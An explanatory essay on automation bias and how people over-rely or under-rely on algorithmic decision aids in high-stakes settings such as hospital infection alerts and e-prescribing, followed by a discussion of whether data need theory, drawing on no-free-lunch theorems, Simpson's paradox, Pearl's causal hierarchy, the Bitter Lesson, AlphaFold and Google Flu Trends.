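# Over-trusting algorithms in high-stakes decisions, and whether data mean anything without a theory

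## What does it mean to trust an algorithm too much?

A decision aid is a computer system whose output a person considers before making a decision. The output may be a score, a ranking, a label, a recommendation or, from a large language model (LLM, a model trained on large amounts of text), an answer in ordinary language. Banks use decision aids to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals use them to identify patients who need attention, and employers use them to sort job applications. People sometimes rely on the output more than its accuracy warrants because of automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or their own checking. Researchers first studied this bias mostly in aviation and industrial control rooms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it persists with newer AI tools, though its size seems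 to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Some argue that data mean nothing until someone supplies a theory, meaning any assumptions that give data a meaning, from the choice of categories to a full causal explanation. If so, a user can misinterpret an algorithm's output in a way that has little to do with the algorithm's error rate.

### From a record to a decision

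A hypothetical hospital wants to catch a dangerous infection early. A nurse records a patient's temperature, pulse and blood results. A model, here a formula whose weights a computer has fitted to the records of past patients, turns those entries into a score between 0 and 1. This patient scores 0.37, above the threshold of 0.30 that the hospital set, so the software puts a red flag beside the patient's name. A doctor sees the flag and orders antibiotics, orders a further test, or examines the patient and does neither.

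The flag gives the doctor less information than the score. Scores of 0.31 and 0.95 produce the same flag, while a score of 0.29 produces none. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. Someone has to decide how many false alarms the hospital should accept, because the data alone can't settle that.

A system can be more than a source of information even when a doctor makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules for federal departments cover systems that only support a decision as well as systems that make one, where the decision could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This seems right, because a doctor who nearly always follows the flag has in effect left the decision to whoever set the threshold.

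### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

The flag is either right or wrong about the patient, and the doctor either goes along with it or does not.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance is following an algorithm's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. An override is any decision to depart from the output, for good or bad reasons.

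Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. They also want trust to be specific to the function and the moment, not just correct overall. A doctor's confidence in the infection flag should not extend to the same software's forecast of discharge dates, and that confidence should fall when, say, the laboratory feed breaks down.

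Researchers do not agree on how to count the four outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used roughly the plain grid above, while another ten used a 2023 scheme that compares a person's answers before and after seeing the output. The two schemes differ, for example, when a doctor already suspects an infection and the algorithm mistakenly flags one. The plain grid counts this as over-reliance, but the 2023 scheme excludes it because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the flag or already held the same opinion.

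The remaining cases yield two fractions. Of the cases where the person began wrong and the output was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched. Of the cases where the person began right and the output was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer. A perfectly discerning user scores 1 on both. Someone who accepts every output scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and someone who ignores every output scores the reverse.

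Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, call over-reliance and under-reliance opposite forms of miscalibrated trust. That is a fair description of a single case, but the same people can over-rely in one case and under-rely in another. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that could consult two AI systems while answering questions. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to correct a wrong answer with right AI advice, and they gave up a right answer for wrong advice 1.7% of the time. When both systems agreed on the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time.

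Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to follow a wrong answer from an algorithm or to reject a right one. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is worse for community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, whereas one who follows a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a doctor rejects an accurate diagnosis and so fails to prevent a death. Which error is worse depends on the quality of care without the algorithm. An unnecessary override does little harm where ordinary care is good, but it may do as much harm as a wrong dose if the hospital bought the system because ordinary care was poor.

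The grid fits single-label predictions better than written answers. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that most of the experiments have used models that predict a single label. An LLM's written answer can be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and a reader may accept only part of it.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice from an algorithm, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

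In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka (1998) measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

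Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

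The aid was 94% reliable, and the students who used it guessed about 82%. By Lee and See's definition they distrusted it, but they still over-relied on it. So underestimating a system doesn't stop people from relying on it too much, and a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to what they will do.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) found much the same in a task closer to real work. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine fictitious patients, each with a list of medicines that included one dangerous choice. For some patients the software gave no alerts, for some it gave correct alerts, and for the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Students could respond to an alert by removing the medicine or by giving a reason to override it. They had a drug reference and instructions to double-check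 with it.

| | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The wrong-alert condition combined a false alarm with a missed danger. Some of the rise in omissions could have come from students feeling that the problem was solved once they had dealt with the false alarm, and the design cannot separate out this effect. By a rough calculation from the figures, if both errors are equally bad, the alerts would need to be correct for about two patients in three before students did better with them than without.

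### What "90% accurate" leaves out

Suppose the infection model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who are ill, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, so the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people assessed, is 5%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
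| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so the vendor can honestly call it 90% accurate. But only 45 of the 140 flags are right, which is about a third. In the notation of probability:

P(ill given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so a small error rate among the healthy produces more false flags than a high success rate among the ill produces correct ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 950 of the 1,000 patients, and so 95% accurate, without finding a single infection.

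In a ward where half of 1,000 patients are ill, the same model produces 450 true flags and 50 false ones, so nine in ten flags are right. A doctor who trusts the flags equally in both wards trusts them too much or too little in at least one.

People, including doctors, find this hard. Von Felten and colleagues give the textbook example of breast cancer screening with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%. A woman who tests positive once has only about a 7% chance of having cancer, but physicians often give the sensitivity as the answer. One remedy is to state the problem in numbers of people rather than percentages, as in the table above. In their own experiment, von Felten and colleagues gave 46 lay participants a tool for telling colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. When its training data contained too many dengue cases, participants became worse at judging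 when to rely on it, and the tool's skew and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The sample was small and the patients were fictitious, but the same problem could arise when developers build a tool during an outbreak and people keep using it afterwards.

The hospital's flag is still useful. It raises the chance of infection from 5% to 32%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.6%. A 32% chance is a good reason to run another test but a poor reason to start a risky treatment. A doctor who treats all 140 flagged patients over-relies on the model in the 95 cases where the patient isn't infected. A doctor who starts ignoring flags because two in three are false will miss 45 infected patients. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If a higher threshold gave a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%, there would be 35 true flags and only 19 false ones, but the model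 would miss 15 infected patients instead of five.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, define a high-stakes decision as one that could lead to a large loss and is costly to reverse. They also find that the prospect of catastrophe does little to stop people from using rules of thumb. Experience does not help much either, since such decisions are rare and provide little feedback.

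Their leading example is a homeowner deciding whether to buy flood insurance, who both makes the choice and bears the loss. With a loan, a diagnosis or a job application, someone other than the decision-maker suffers from a mistake, so a third property matters: whether the person affected can contest the result. The European Union's AI Act covers all three. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, its criteria for classing further systems as high-risk include the extent of the harm, how easily the outcome can be corrected or reversed, whether those affected can reasonably opt out, and how much power the system's user has over them.

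Canada turns similar considerations into a score. A government department that plans to automate a decision answers 65 questions about risk in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2026), and the answers place the project in one of four levels. The level depends partly on the decision's effects on rights, health and economic interests, and on its duration and reversibility. At every level, departments must offer people a way to challenge the decision. By these standards, a film recommendation has about the lowest stakes possible, while a refused mortgage has higher stakes, particularly if the applicant never learns that there was a score.

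### Being wrong about what an output is about

Users need to know more than a system's error rates. According to Lee and See, trust in a system can rest on its performance, its process (how it works), and its purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). A user who knows how well a system performs can still be mistaken about its purpose.

The invented hospital shows how. Its model's target, the recorded quantity it learned to predict, was whether a doctor had entered a diagnosis of infection. The old records do not show whether the patient actually had one, so a past patient whose infection nobody noticed appears in them as healthy. If the model fails to flag a similar patient, and the hospital checks its accuracy against records of the same kind, the miss counts as a success. A doctor might therefore know the false alarm rate precisely and still think the flag predicts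 infection, when it predicts what colleagues would have written down. More testing against the same records would not expose the mistake. Somebody has to ask how the entries were made and what they represent, which the records alone cannot show.

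## Why might data mean nothing without a theory?

The invented hospital's records could not show what its infection flag predicts, and some philosophers and computer scientists think that every set of data has a gap like this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can record anything without first deciding what to look for and how to sort it.
2. Past cases are compatible with any result in a new case, so a prediction needs an assumption about which patterns carry over.
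3. Records of what happened do not settle what would happen if someone acted differently, so choosing an action needs an assumption about causes.
4. Therefore data mean nothing without a theory.

"Theory" could stand for at least four things here.

| Sense of "theory" | What it settles | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Categories and measurement | What counts as a case, a feature and a result | The temperature at which a patient has a fever |
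| Inductive bias | Which patterns carry over to new cases | Patients with similar readings run similar risks |
| Causal model | What affects what | Antibiotics change the course of an infection |
| Full explanation | Why it does | How bacteria cause illness and how the drug kills them |

The premises are about categories, inductive bias and causal models, but the conclusion sounds like a claim about full explanations, which the premises don't cover. People on opposite sides can therefore both be partly right. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, denies that any learning from data is free of theory, but uses "theory" broadly enough to include any prior conception of the subject. Chris Anderson, who announced "the end of theory" in *Wired* in 2008, meant scientific models and causal explanations.

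### Deciding what to observe

The philosopher Karl Popper once opened a lecture in Vienna by telling physics students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper's point was that observers need a problem or an interest to choose what to observe, and words for its properties to describe it.

Popper thought the same was true of noticing a repetition. No two events are alike in every respect, so they count as a repetition only if someone treats them as alike. He cites puppies that sniffed a lighted cigarette once and fled. A few days later they ran off sneezing at the sight of a roll of white paper, which to them was the same thing again. He also had no doubt that someone could build a machine that learns laws from sequences of coloured counters, but its makers would have to decide in advance which counters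 count as the same and what kinds of law the machine could find.

Popper's definition of "theory" is very broad, though. It includes a hungry animal's division of its surroundings into what it can and can't eat. He traced each hypothesis back to earlier ones and finally to inborn expectations, such as a baby's expectation of being fed, and he stressed that these expectations can be wrong.

Reading a scientific instrument requires some theory. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a visitor to a laboratory who finds a man watching an iron bar swing. The man explains that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the bar, but he couldn't write down the result without some knowledge of electricity. Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher, took the idea further in 1958. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the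 same dawn. Tycho believed that the Sun travels round a fixed Earth, while Kepler believed that the Earth turns. Hanson argued that in an important sense they see different things.

Even if observation depends on theory in this way, the history of these two astronomers suggests that an observation can still count against the observer's theory. Kepler used Tycho's own measurements to work out that Mars moves round the Sun in an ellipse, which contradicted Tycho's system. The two men could agree on where Mars stood in the sky on a given night without sharing a theory of the planets, as long as they measured angles and times in the same way.

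Even so, small choices about measurement can matter a lot. Andrews lists several, including whether to record something as a category, a rank or a quantity, and how often to sample it. If a nurse only ticks "fever", a patient at 38.1°C looks the same in the data as one at 40.5°C, and no later analysis of the ticks can tell them apart.

The philosopher Sabina Leonelli takes a stronger position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data*. On her "relational" view, an object is a datum only when someone treats it as actual or potential evidence for a claim. A tourist's photograph of a plant becomes a datum if a botanist uses it to study the plants of that region, and stops being one if the botanist loses interest. Leonelli rejects the view that data are fixed representations of the world whose meaning good methods reveal. The hospital's diagnosis entries could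 be evidence about infections, or about how hard doctors look for them.

Lyon (2015), in *Data*, gives an example that is awkward for this view. Everyone has forgotten a faulty microphone that picks up only coughs, and its recordings pile up on a distant server. Lyon thinks the server holds data on coughing, although nobody has treated the recordings as evidence of anything. (Lyon aims the example at a different definition, on which data represent what somebody takes to be facts.) Leonelli could answer that the recordings are potential evidence, but then almost any object would count as data. Whether or not the recordings are already data, someone can use them to measure flu in the office only if they connect coughing with flu. They also need to know about the fault, or they will mistake a day of healthy conversation for an empty office.

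### Seven patients out of eight

Suppose the hospital describes patients by three yes/no signs, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of patient. Suppose also that the signs completely determine who is infected, and that doctors have seen seven of the eight kinds.

| Fever | Fast pulse | Raised white cells | Infected? | Rule: at least two signs | Rule: exactly two signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
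| No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet seen | Yes | No |

Both rules fit everything the doctors have seen, but they disagree about the patient with all three signs. Most doctors would choose "at least two" because more signs of illness usually mean more illness. This reason is sensible, but it comes from what they know about bodies, not from the seven rows. The other rule would be correct if the three signs together meant a drug reaction instead.

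The same thing happens whatever the seven results are. Each of the eight kinds of patient is either infected or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Seven observations eliminate all but two of them, one that classifies the eighth kind as infected and one that doesn't. If doctors had seen only four kinds, 16 rules would remain, and for each unseen kind, half of them would predict infection.

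In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a machine learning program cannot make predictions from examples alone. If a program keeps every possible rule that fits its examples and lets those rules vote on an unseen case, the vote is always tied, so the program can only repeat what it has stored. To predict anything, it needs an inductive bias, which is a reason to prefer one rule over another besides how well each fits the examples. The word "bias" implies no criticism here.

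Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use a similar example to show what happens on average. They describe bowls of oatmeal by three features and suppose that someone has tasted six of the eight kinds. The other two could turn out in four ways. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. If all four are equally likely, its expected error is

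(0 + ½ + ½ + 1) / 4 = ½

which is what a coin toss would achieve. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, the "no-free-lunch" theorems. Take any training data *d* and any two learning algorithms, A and B. If every possible truth is equally likely, and under certain conditions on how one scores mistakes, the expected errors on cases outside the data are equal:

E(error | *d*, A) = E(error | *d*, B)

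In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several methods on it and keeps the best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this researcher with a colleague who keeps the worst. Over all possible truths, the colleague wins as often as the researcher, if one weights each win by its size. Wolpert grants that cases where the colleague wins are hard to construct, and that no scientist would want to copy him. But the preference for cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that, according to Wolpert, nobody has stated formally. A vendor who tests an infection model on held-back patients relies on the same assumption.

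Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weighting. If every truth is equally likely, the next case is fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen, so the theorem rules out learning by assumption. Wolpert replies that the weighting is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a belief about the world, and that anyone who thinks the real world is more favourable to learning still has to show that it favours their particular algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the weighting, since he is the one claiming that all algorithms are equivalent. They seem right about that, but the case for inductive bias doesn't need the equivalence claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own weaker result, which uses no weighting, is that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

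### Can simplicity or experience fill the gap?

A natural reply is that a learner should choose the simplest rule that fits the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the no-free-lunch theorems ignore the structure of the world, and that induction provably works if one prefers simple theories and assumes a general tendency towards order. This is a good reason to expect learning to succeed, but it still means that data need a theory, because the preference for simplicity and the tendency towards order are both assumptions that someone brings to the data.

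It is also hard to say what makes a rule simple. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to show this. With 2030 as the cutoff date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue have the same evidence, but the second person expects an emerald that nobody examines until 2030 to be blue.

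"Grue" seems contrived because its definition contains a date. Goodman replied that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and bleen otherwise", and would find "green" contrived. Goodman's solution was that we may extend "green" to new cases because people have long used that word to make predictions, which is a fact about human habits rather than about emeralds.

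Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an arithmetical version. Someone wants to learn a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18, like a clock face. The function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. The obvious guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which turns 0 into 0. But

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11)

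fits just as well, since the product is zero at all three observed points, and it turns 0 into 9. Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small family of formulas so as not to fit the data by luck. That is no help here, because each formula belongs to a family of exactly 361 members. One family merely feels more natural.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies again when we use past experience, such as the success of simple formulas, to decide which families to trust. If each past problem counts as a single observation, the next problem is as open as the eighth patient was. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes a fixed function and survives only if it answers the day's test correctly. Creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth, unless the original population already favoured some functions over others.

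They suspect that real populations always did, because simple chemical machinery computes some functions much more readily than others. If so, the original bias came from chemistry, and no person had to think of it. They propose favouring rules that are short to state given all the information one already has. They admit that without that qualification, any preference could be called "simple" in a suitably chosen language.

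Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a more practical way to deal with the problem. Many standard learning methods take as input both the data and a set of candidate rules that someone has chosen. Mathematicians can prove that such a method does nearly as well as the best rule in the set, but not that the set contains a good rule. A hospital that buys a trained model is relying on that choice of rules, usually without knowing what it was.

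### Two treatments for kidney stones

Even a model that predicts perfectly may not show anyone what to do. Doctors compared two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery (treatment A) and removal through a small puncture (treatment B), with 350 patients in each group.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
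| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B for both small and large stones, but B did better overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) defines as an association in a whole population that changes, disappears or reverses within subgroups. The name comes from Edward Simpson's 1951 paper, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described the paradox around 1900.

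Treatment A's advantage was hidden because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with fewer than a quarter of B's patients. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* measures the associations on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association is 0.52 between stone size and treatment, 0.20 between stone size and success, and only 0.06 between treatment and success.

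To compare the treatments fairly, one can ask how each would have done with the same mix of stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* does this by giving both treatments the mix found among all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones and 49% large. In the notation of causal inference, "do(A)" means that everyone gets treatment A, whatever their doctor would have chosen:

P(success | do(A)) = 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 ≈ 0.83

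P(success | do(B)) = 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 ≈ 0.78

So treatment A does better by about five percentage points. The calculation treats stone size as a confounder, something that affects both which treatment a patient gets and how well the patient does.

The same numbers could describe a different study, in which a coin toss decided who got which treatment and the labels "small" and "large" were replaced by "normal" and "high" blood pressure a week after treatment. In that study, treatment A raises blood pressure in many patients, and patients with high blood pressure recover less often. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would leave out the harm A does by raising it. The fair comparison is therefore the bottom row of the table, where B does better.

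The two stories have identical figures but opposite recommendations because the third variable comes before the treatment in one and results from it in the other. A reader cannot tell which is which from the figures. Bonovas and Piovani attribute the paradox to an overlooked confounder and its uneven distribution, which explains the stones example well but not the blood pressure one.

Timing alone isn't enough to establish how the treatments compare, either. Stone size came before the treatment, but so did the patients' age and general health, and surgeons may have considered those too when choosing a treatment. If they did, the five-point advantage could be too high or too low.

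If doctors go on choosing treatments as before, 78% and 83% are the right figures for an insurer who knows only which treatment a patient had and wants to predict whether it worked. The insurer needs the pattern to hold for new patients but, unlike a doctor choosing a treatment, doesn't need a causal model.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove that the problem in the kidney stone example is typical. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort questions into three layers. The first, seeing, covers which things occur together, such as how often treated patients recover. The second, doing, covers what would happen if someone intervened. The third, imagining, covers what would have happened to a particular patient under a different choice.

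They describe the world with a structural causal model, which has background factors, the probabilities of those factors, and a rule that determines each observed variable from those factors and other variables. Anyone who knew the whole model could answer the questions in all three layers. In practice people have only data, and one of their examples shows how little data alone can settle. The example has four equally common types of patient.

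| Type | Treated? | Recovered? | Would recover if treated? | Would recover if untreated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The records contain only the "treated" and "recovered" columns, and half of the treated patients recovered, as did half of the untreated ones. These records could come from a world where the treatment is useless, or from one where treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75% because the treatment helps only patients who did not get it. Adding more patients would not distinguish the two, since even a million records would fall into the same four equal groups.

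A randomised trial would tell these two worlds apart, but it might still leave questions about imagining unanswered. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't. The drug might do nothing, or half the patients might survive only with it and the other half only without it. The trial would give the same result in either case, but if a patient took the drug and died, the drug was to blame only in the second case, because in the first the patient would have died anyway.

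The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these examples. For almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question in the layer above it. "Almost every" means that if someone drew a causal model at random, from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. So to answer a question about doing, one must already know something about doing or imagining. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out".

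Researchers can still sometimes learn about causes without an experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and they spend much of their work on the exceptions. A researcher who can draw a diagram of what affects what, without knowing how strongly, can often calculate the effect of an action from ordinary records. With a few fairly mild assumptions, researchers can even recover parts of the diagram from the records. Both approaches still require assumptions. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review, describes the field as needing assumptions beyond those used to study associations.

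### How much theory is enough?

A causal model contains far less than a full explanation. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different remedies to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until nearly two centuries later, and Lind's own ideas about the disease, which involved blocked perspiration, were wrong. He could learn that citrus worked without knowing why, because he had sensible categories, compared the remedies, and assumed that other sailors would respond in the same way.

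Explanations are still useful because they help people foresee when a pattern will stop holding. In the nineteenth century the Royal Navy replaced lemons with limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. People who thought acidity cured scurvy had no reason to expect limes to fail.

The four-step argument proves less than its conclusion suggests. All data require categories. Any claim about cases that nobody has recorded also requires an inductive bias, which may be unconscious, built into a machine, or false. Deciding how to act requires causal knowledge, from an experiment or from assumptions about what affects what, though prediction alone often doesn't. None of the arguments shows that anyone needs a full explanation.

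Saying that data mean nothing without a theory is too strong. The data from the seven patients eliminated 254 of the 256 possible rules, though they did not determine the answer for the eighth patient. Reasoning about oatmeal or emeralds could not have eliminated those rules.

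## Does the success of machine learning refute that argument?

Machine learning systems recognise speech, translate languages and predict protein shapes, although nobody programmed them with a full explanation of speech, language or protein folding. These successes refute the idea that people must explain something before a machine can predict it. They don't show that a machine can learn from data without assumptions, and the best-known examples contain many.

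### The case against theory

In *The End of Theory* (2008), Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, argued that scientists no longer needed to propose a model and test it, because with enough data "correlation is enough". Google ranked web pages by the links leading to them, with no account of why one page was better than another. The biologist Craig Venter began sequencing DNA from seawater in 2003 and from air in 2005, and discovered thousands of unknown species. He didn't know what they looked like or how they lived, because all he had for each was a stretch of DNA unlike any other in the database.

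*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers better evidence. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, until general methods with far more computing power overtook those programs. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, not on an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go 20 years later, helped by programs that learned from playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

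This history is hard to dismiss, because the experts had decades to turn their knowledge into better programs. If a program needed a theory of chess or speech, the programs without one should have done worse. The history also gives us good reason to be suspicious when experts insist that no machine could manage without their theory.

People still built knowledge or assumptions into each of these systems. The chess and Go programmers gave their programs the complete rules and the definition of winning. Sutton grants that modern vision networks keep convolution, which looks for the same pattern in every part of an image. The assumption that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner is much weaker than a theory of cats, but it is still an inductive bias.

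Anderson's examples rely on assumptions too. Counting links works only if people tend to link to pages they find useful, and it works less well once people create links just to climb the rankings. Venter could treat an unfamiliar stretch of DNA as evidence of a new species only because biologists already knew something about how DNA differs between species.

LLMs learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, and that text is full of their theories about medicine, physics and each other. This weakens the case for Anderson, even though LLMs may look like his best support because they learn with little guidance about grammar or meaning. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton called LLMs "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter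 lesson. By his own account, though, such a system still needs a goal, so someone has to decide what counts as a reward.

### What AlphaFold's designers assumed

Andrews calls the belief that scientists should minimise or even eliminate theory the "theory-free ideal", and argues that it mostly hides assumptions. The main example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, which contributed to a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acid, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein does. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids from a gene fairly easily, but the shape is very hard to predict.

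AlphaFold's designers relied on existing biology and chemistry at every stage:

| Stage | What the designers did | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Supplied the sequences of related proteins | Amino acids that vary together across related proteins may be touching |
| Framing | Treated the protein as a network that links nearby amino acids | Closeness in space is what the system has to work out |
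| Training | Penalised wrongly oriented amino acids and impossible chemical bonds | Chemists already know which arrangements are possible |
| Testing | Compared predictions with experimental structures | The experiments reveal the real shape |

The cleverest assumption is about the input. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Over millions of years this leaves a pattern in the sequences, but only someone who knows about evolution would think to look for it.

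AlphaFold still partly supports Anderson's view, because it predicts protein shapes without a full explanation of how proteins fold. Sutton could add that a later system with more computing power might not need the rules about chemical bonds, and he may be right. That system would still need experimental structures to learn from, and researchers can't turn laboratory measurements into the positions of atoms without a lot of physics.

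Andrews contrasts AlphaFold with a popular method in transcriptomics, the study of which genes are active in a cell. Researchers compress measurements of thousands of genes into a flat map on which similar cells should form clusters. Supporters like the method because it seems free of human preconceptions. In 2021, the biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a simple shape they already knew. The map obscured the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

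Two examples can't establish that theory separates good uses of machine learning from bad ones, and a researcher with a firm but mistaken theory could also have misread the map. But the transcriptomics case does show that a researcher without a hypothesis can still be making assumptions. Flattening thousands of dimensions into two distorts some distances, so the method preserves some at the expense of others, whether or not the researcher knows which.

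### Would more data be enough?

Anderson argued that theory was a substitute for data, and that people could drop theory once they had enough data. Google tried something like this with Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

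With so many candidates, some terms will match by luck. Even one in a million would be 50 terms. Others match for reasons unrelated to illness. Searches about high school basketball rose and fell with flu because both have a winter season. The engineers removed such terms by hand, using their own idea of what is connected with flu. The terms they kept still partly tracked winter, and the system missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

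Google revised the system that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 weeks out of 108. At one point they were more than double the CDC's figures. A simple projection from the CDC's own earlier reports had an average error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Google's system. One likely reason for the overestimates is that Google had changed its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could increase searches about flu even if the number of flu cases stayed the same. The searches still contained useful information, since combining them with the CDC's reports reduced the error to 0.23. But old searches, however many Google had, could not have shown what people would type after it redesigned the page.

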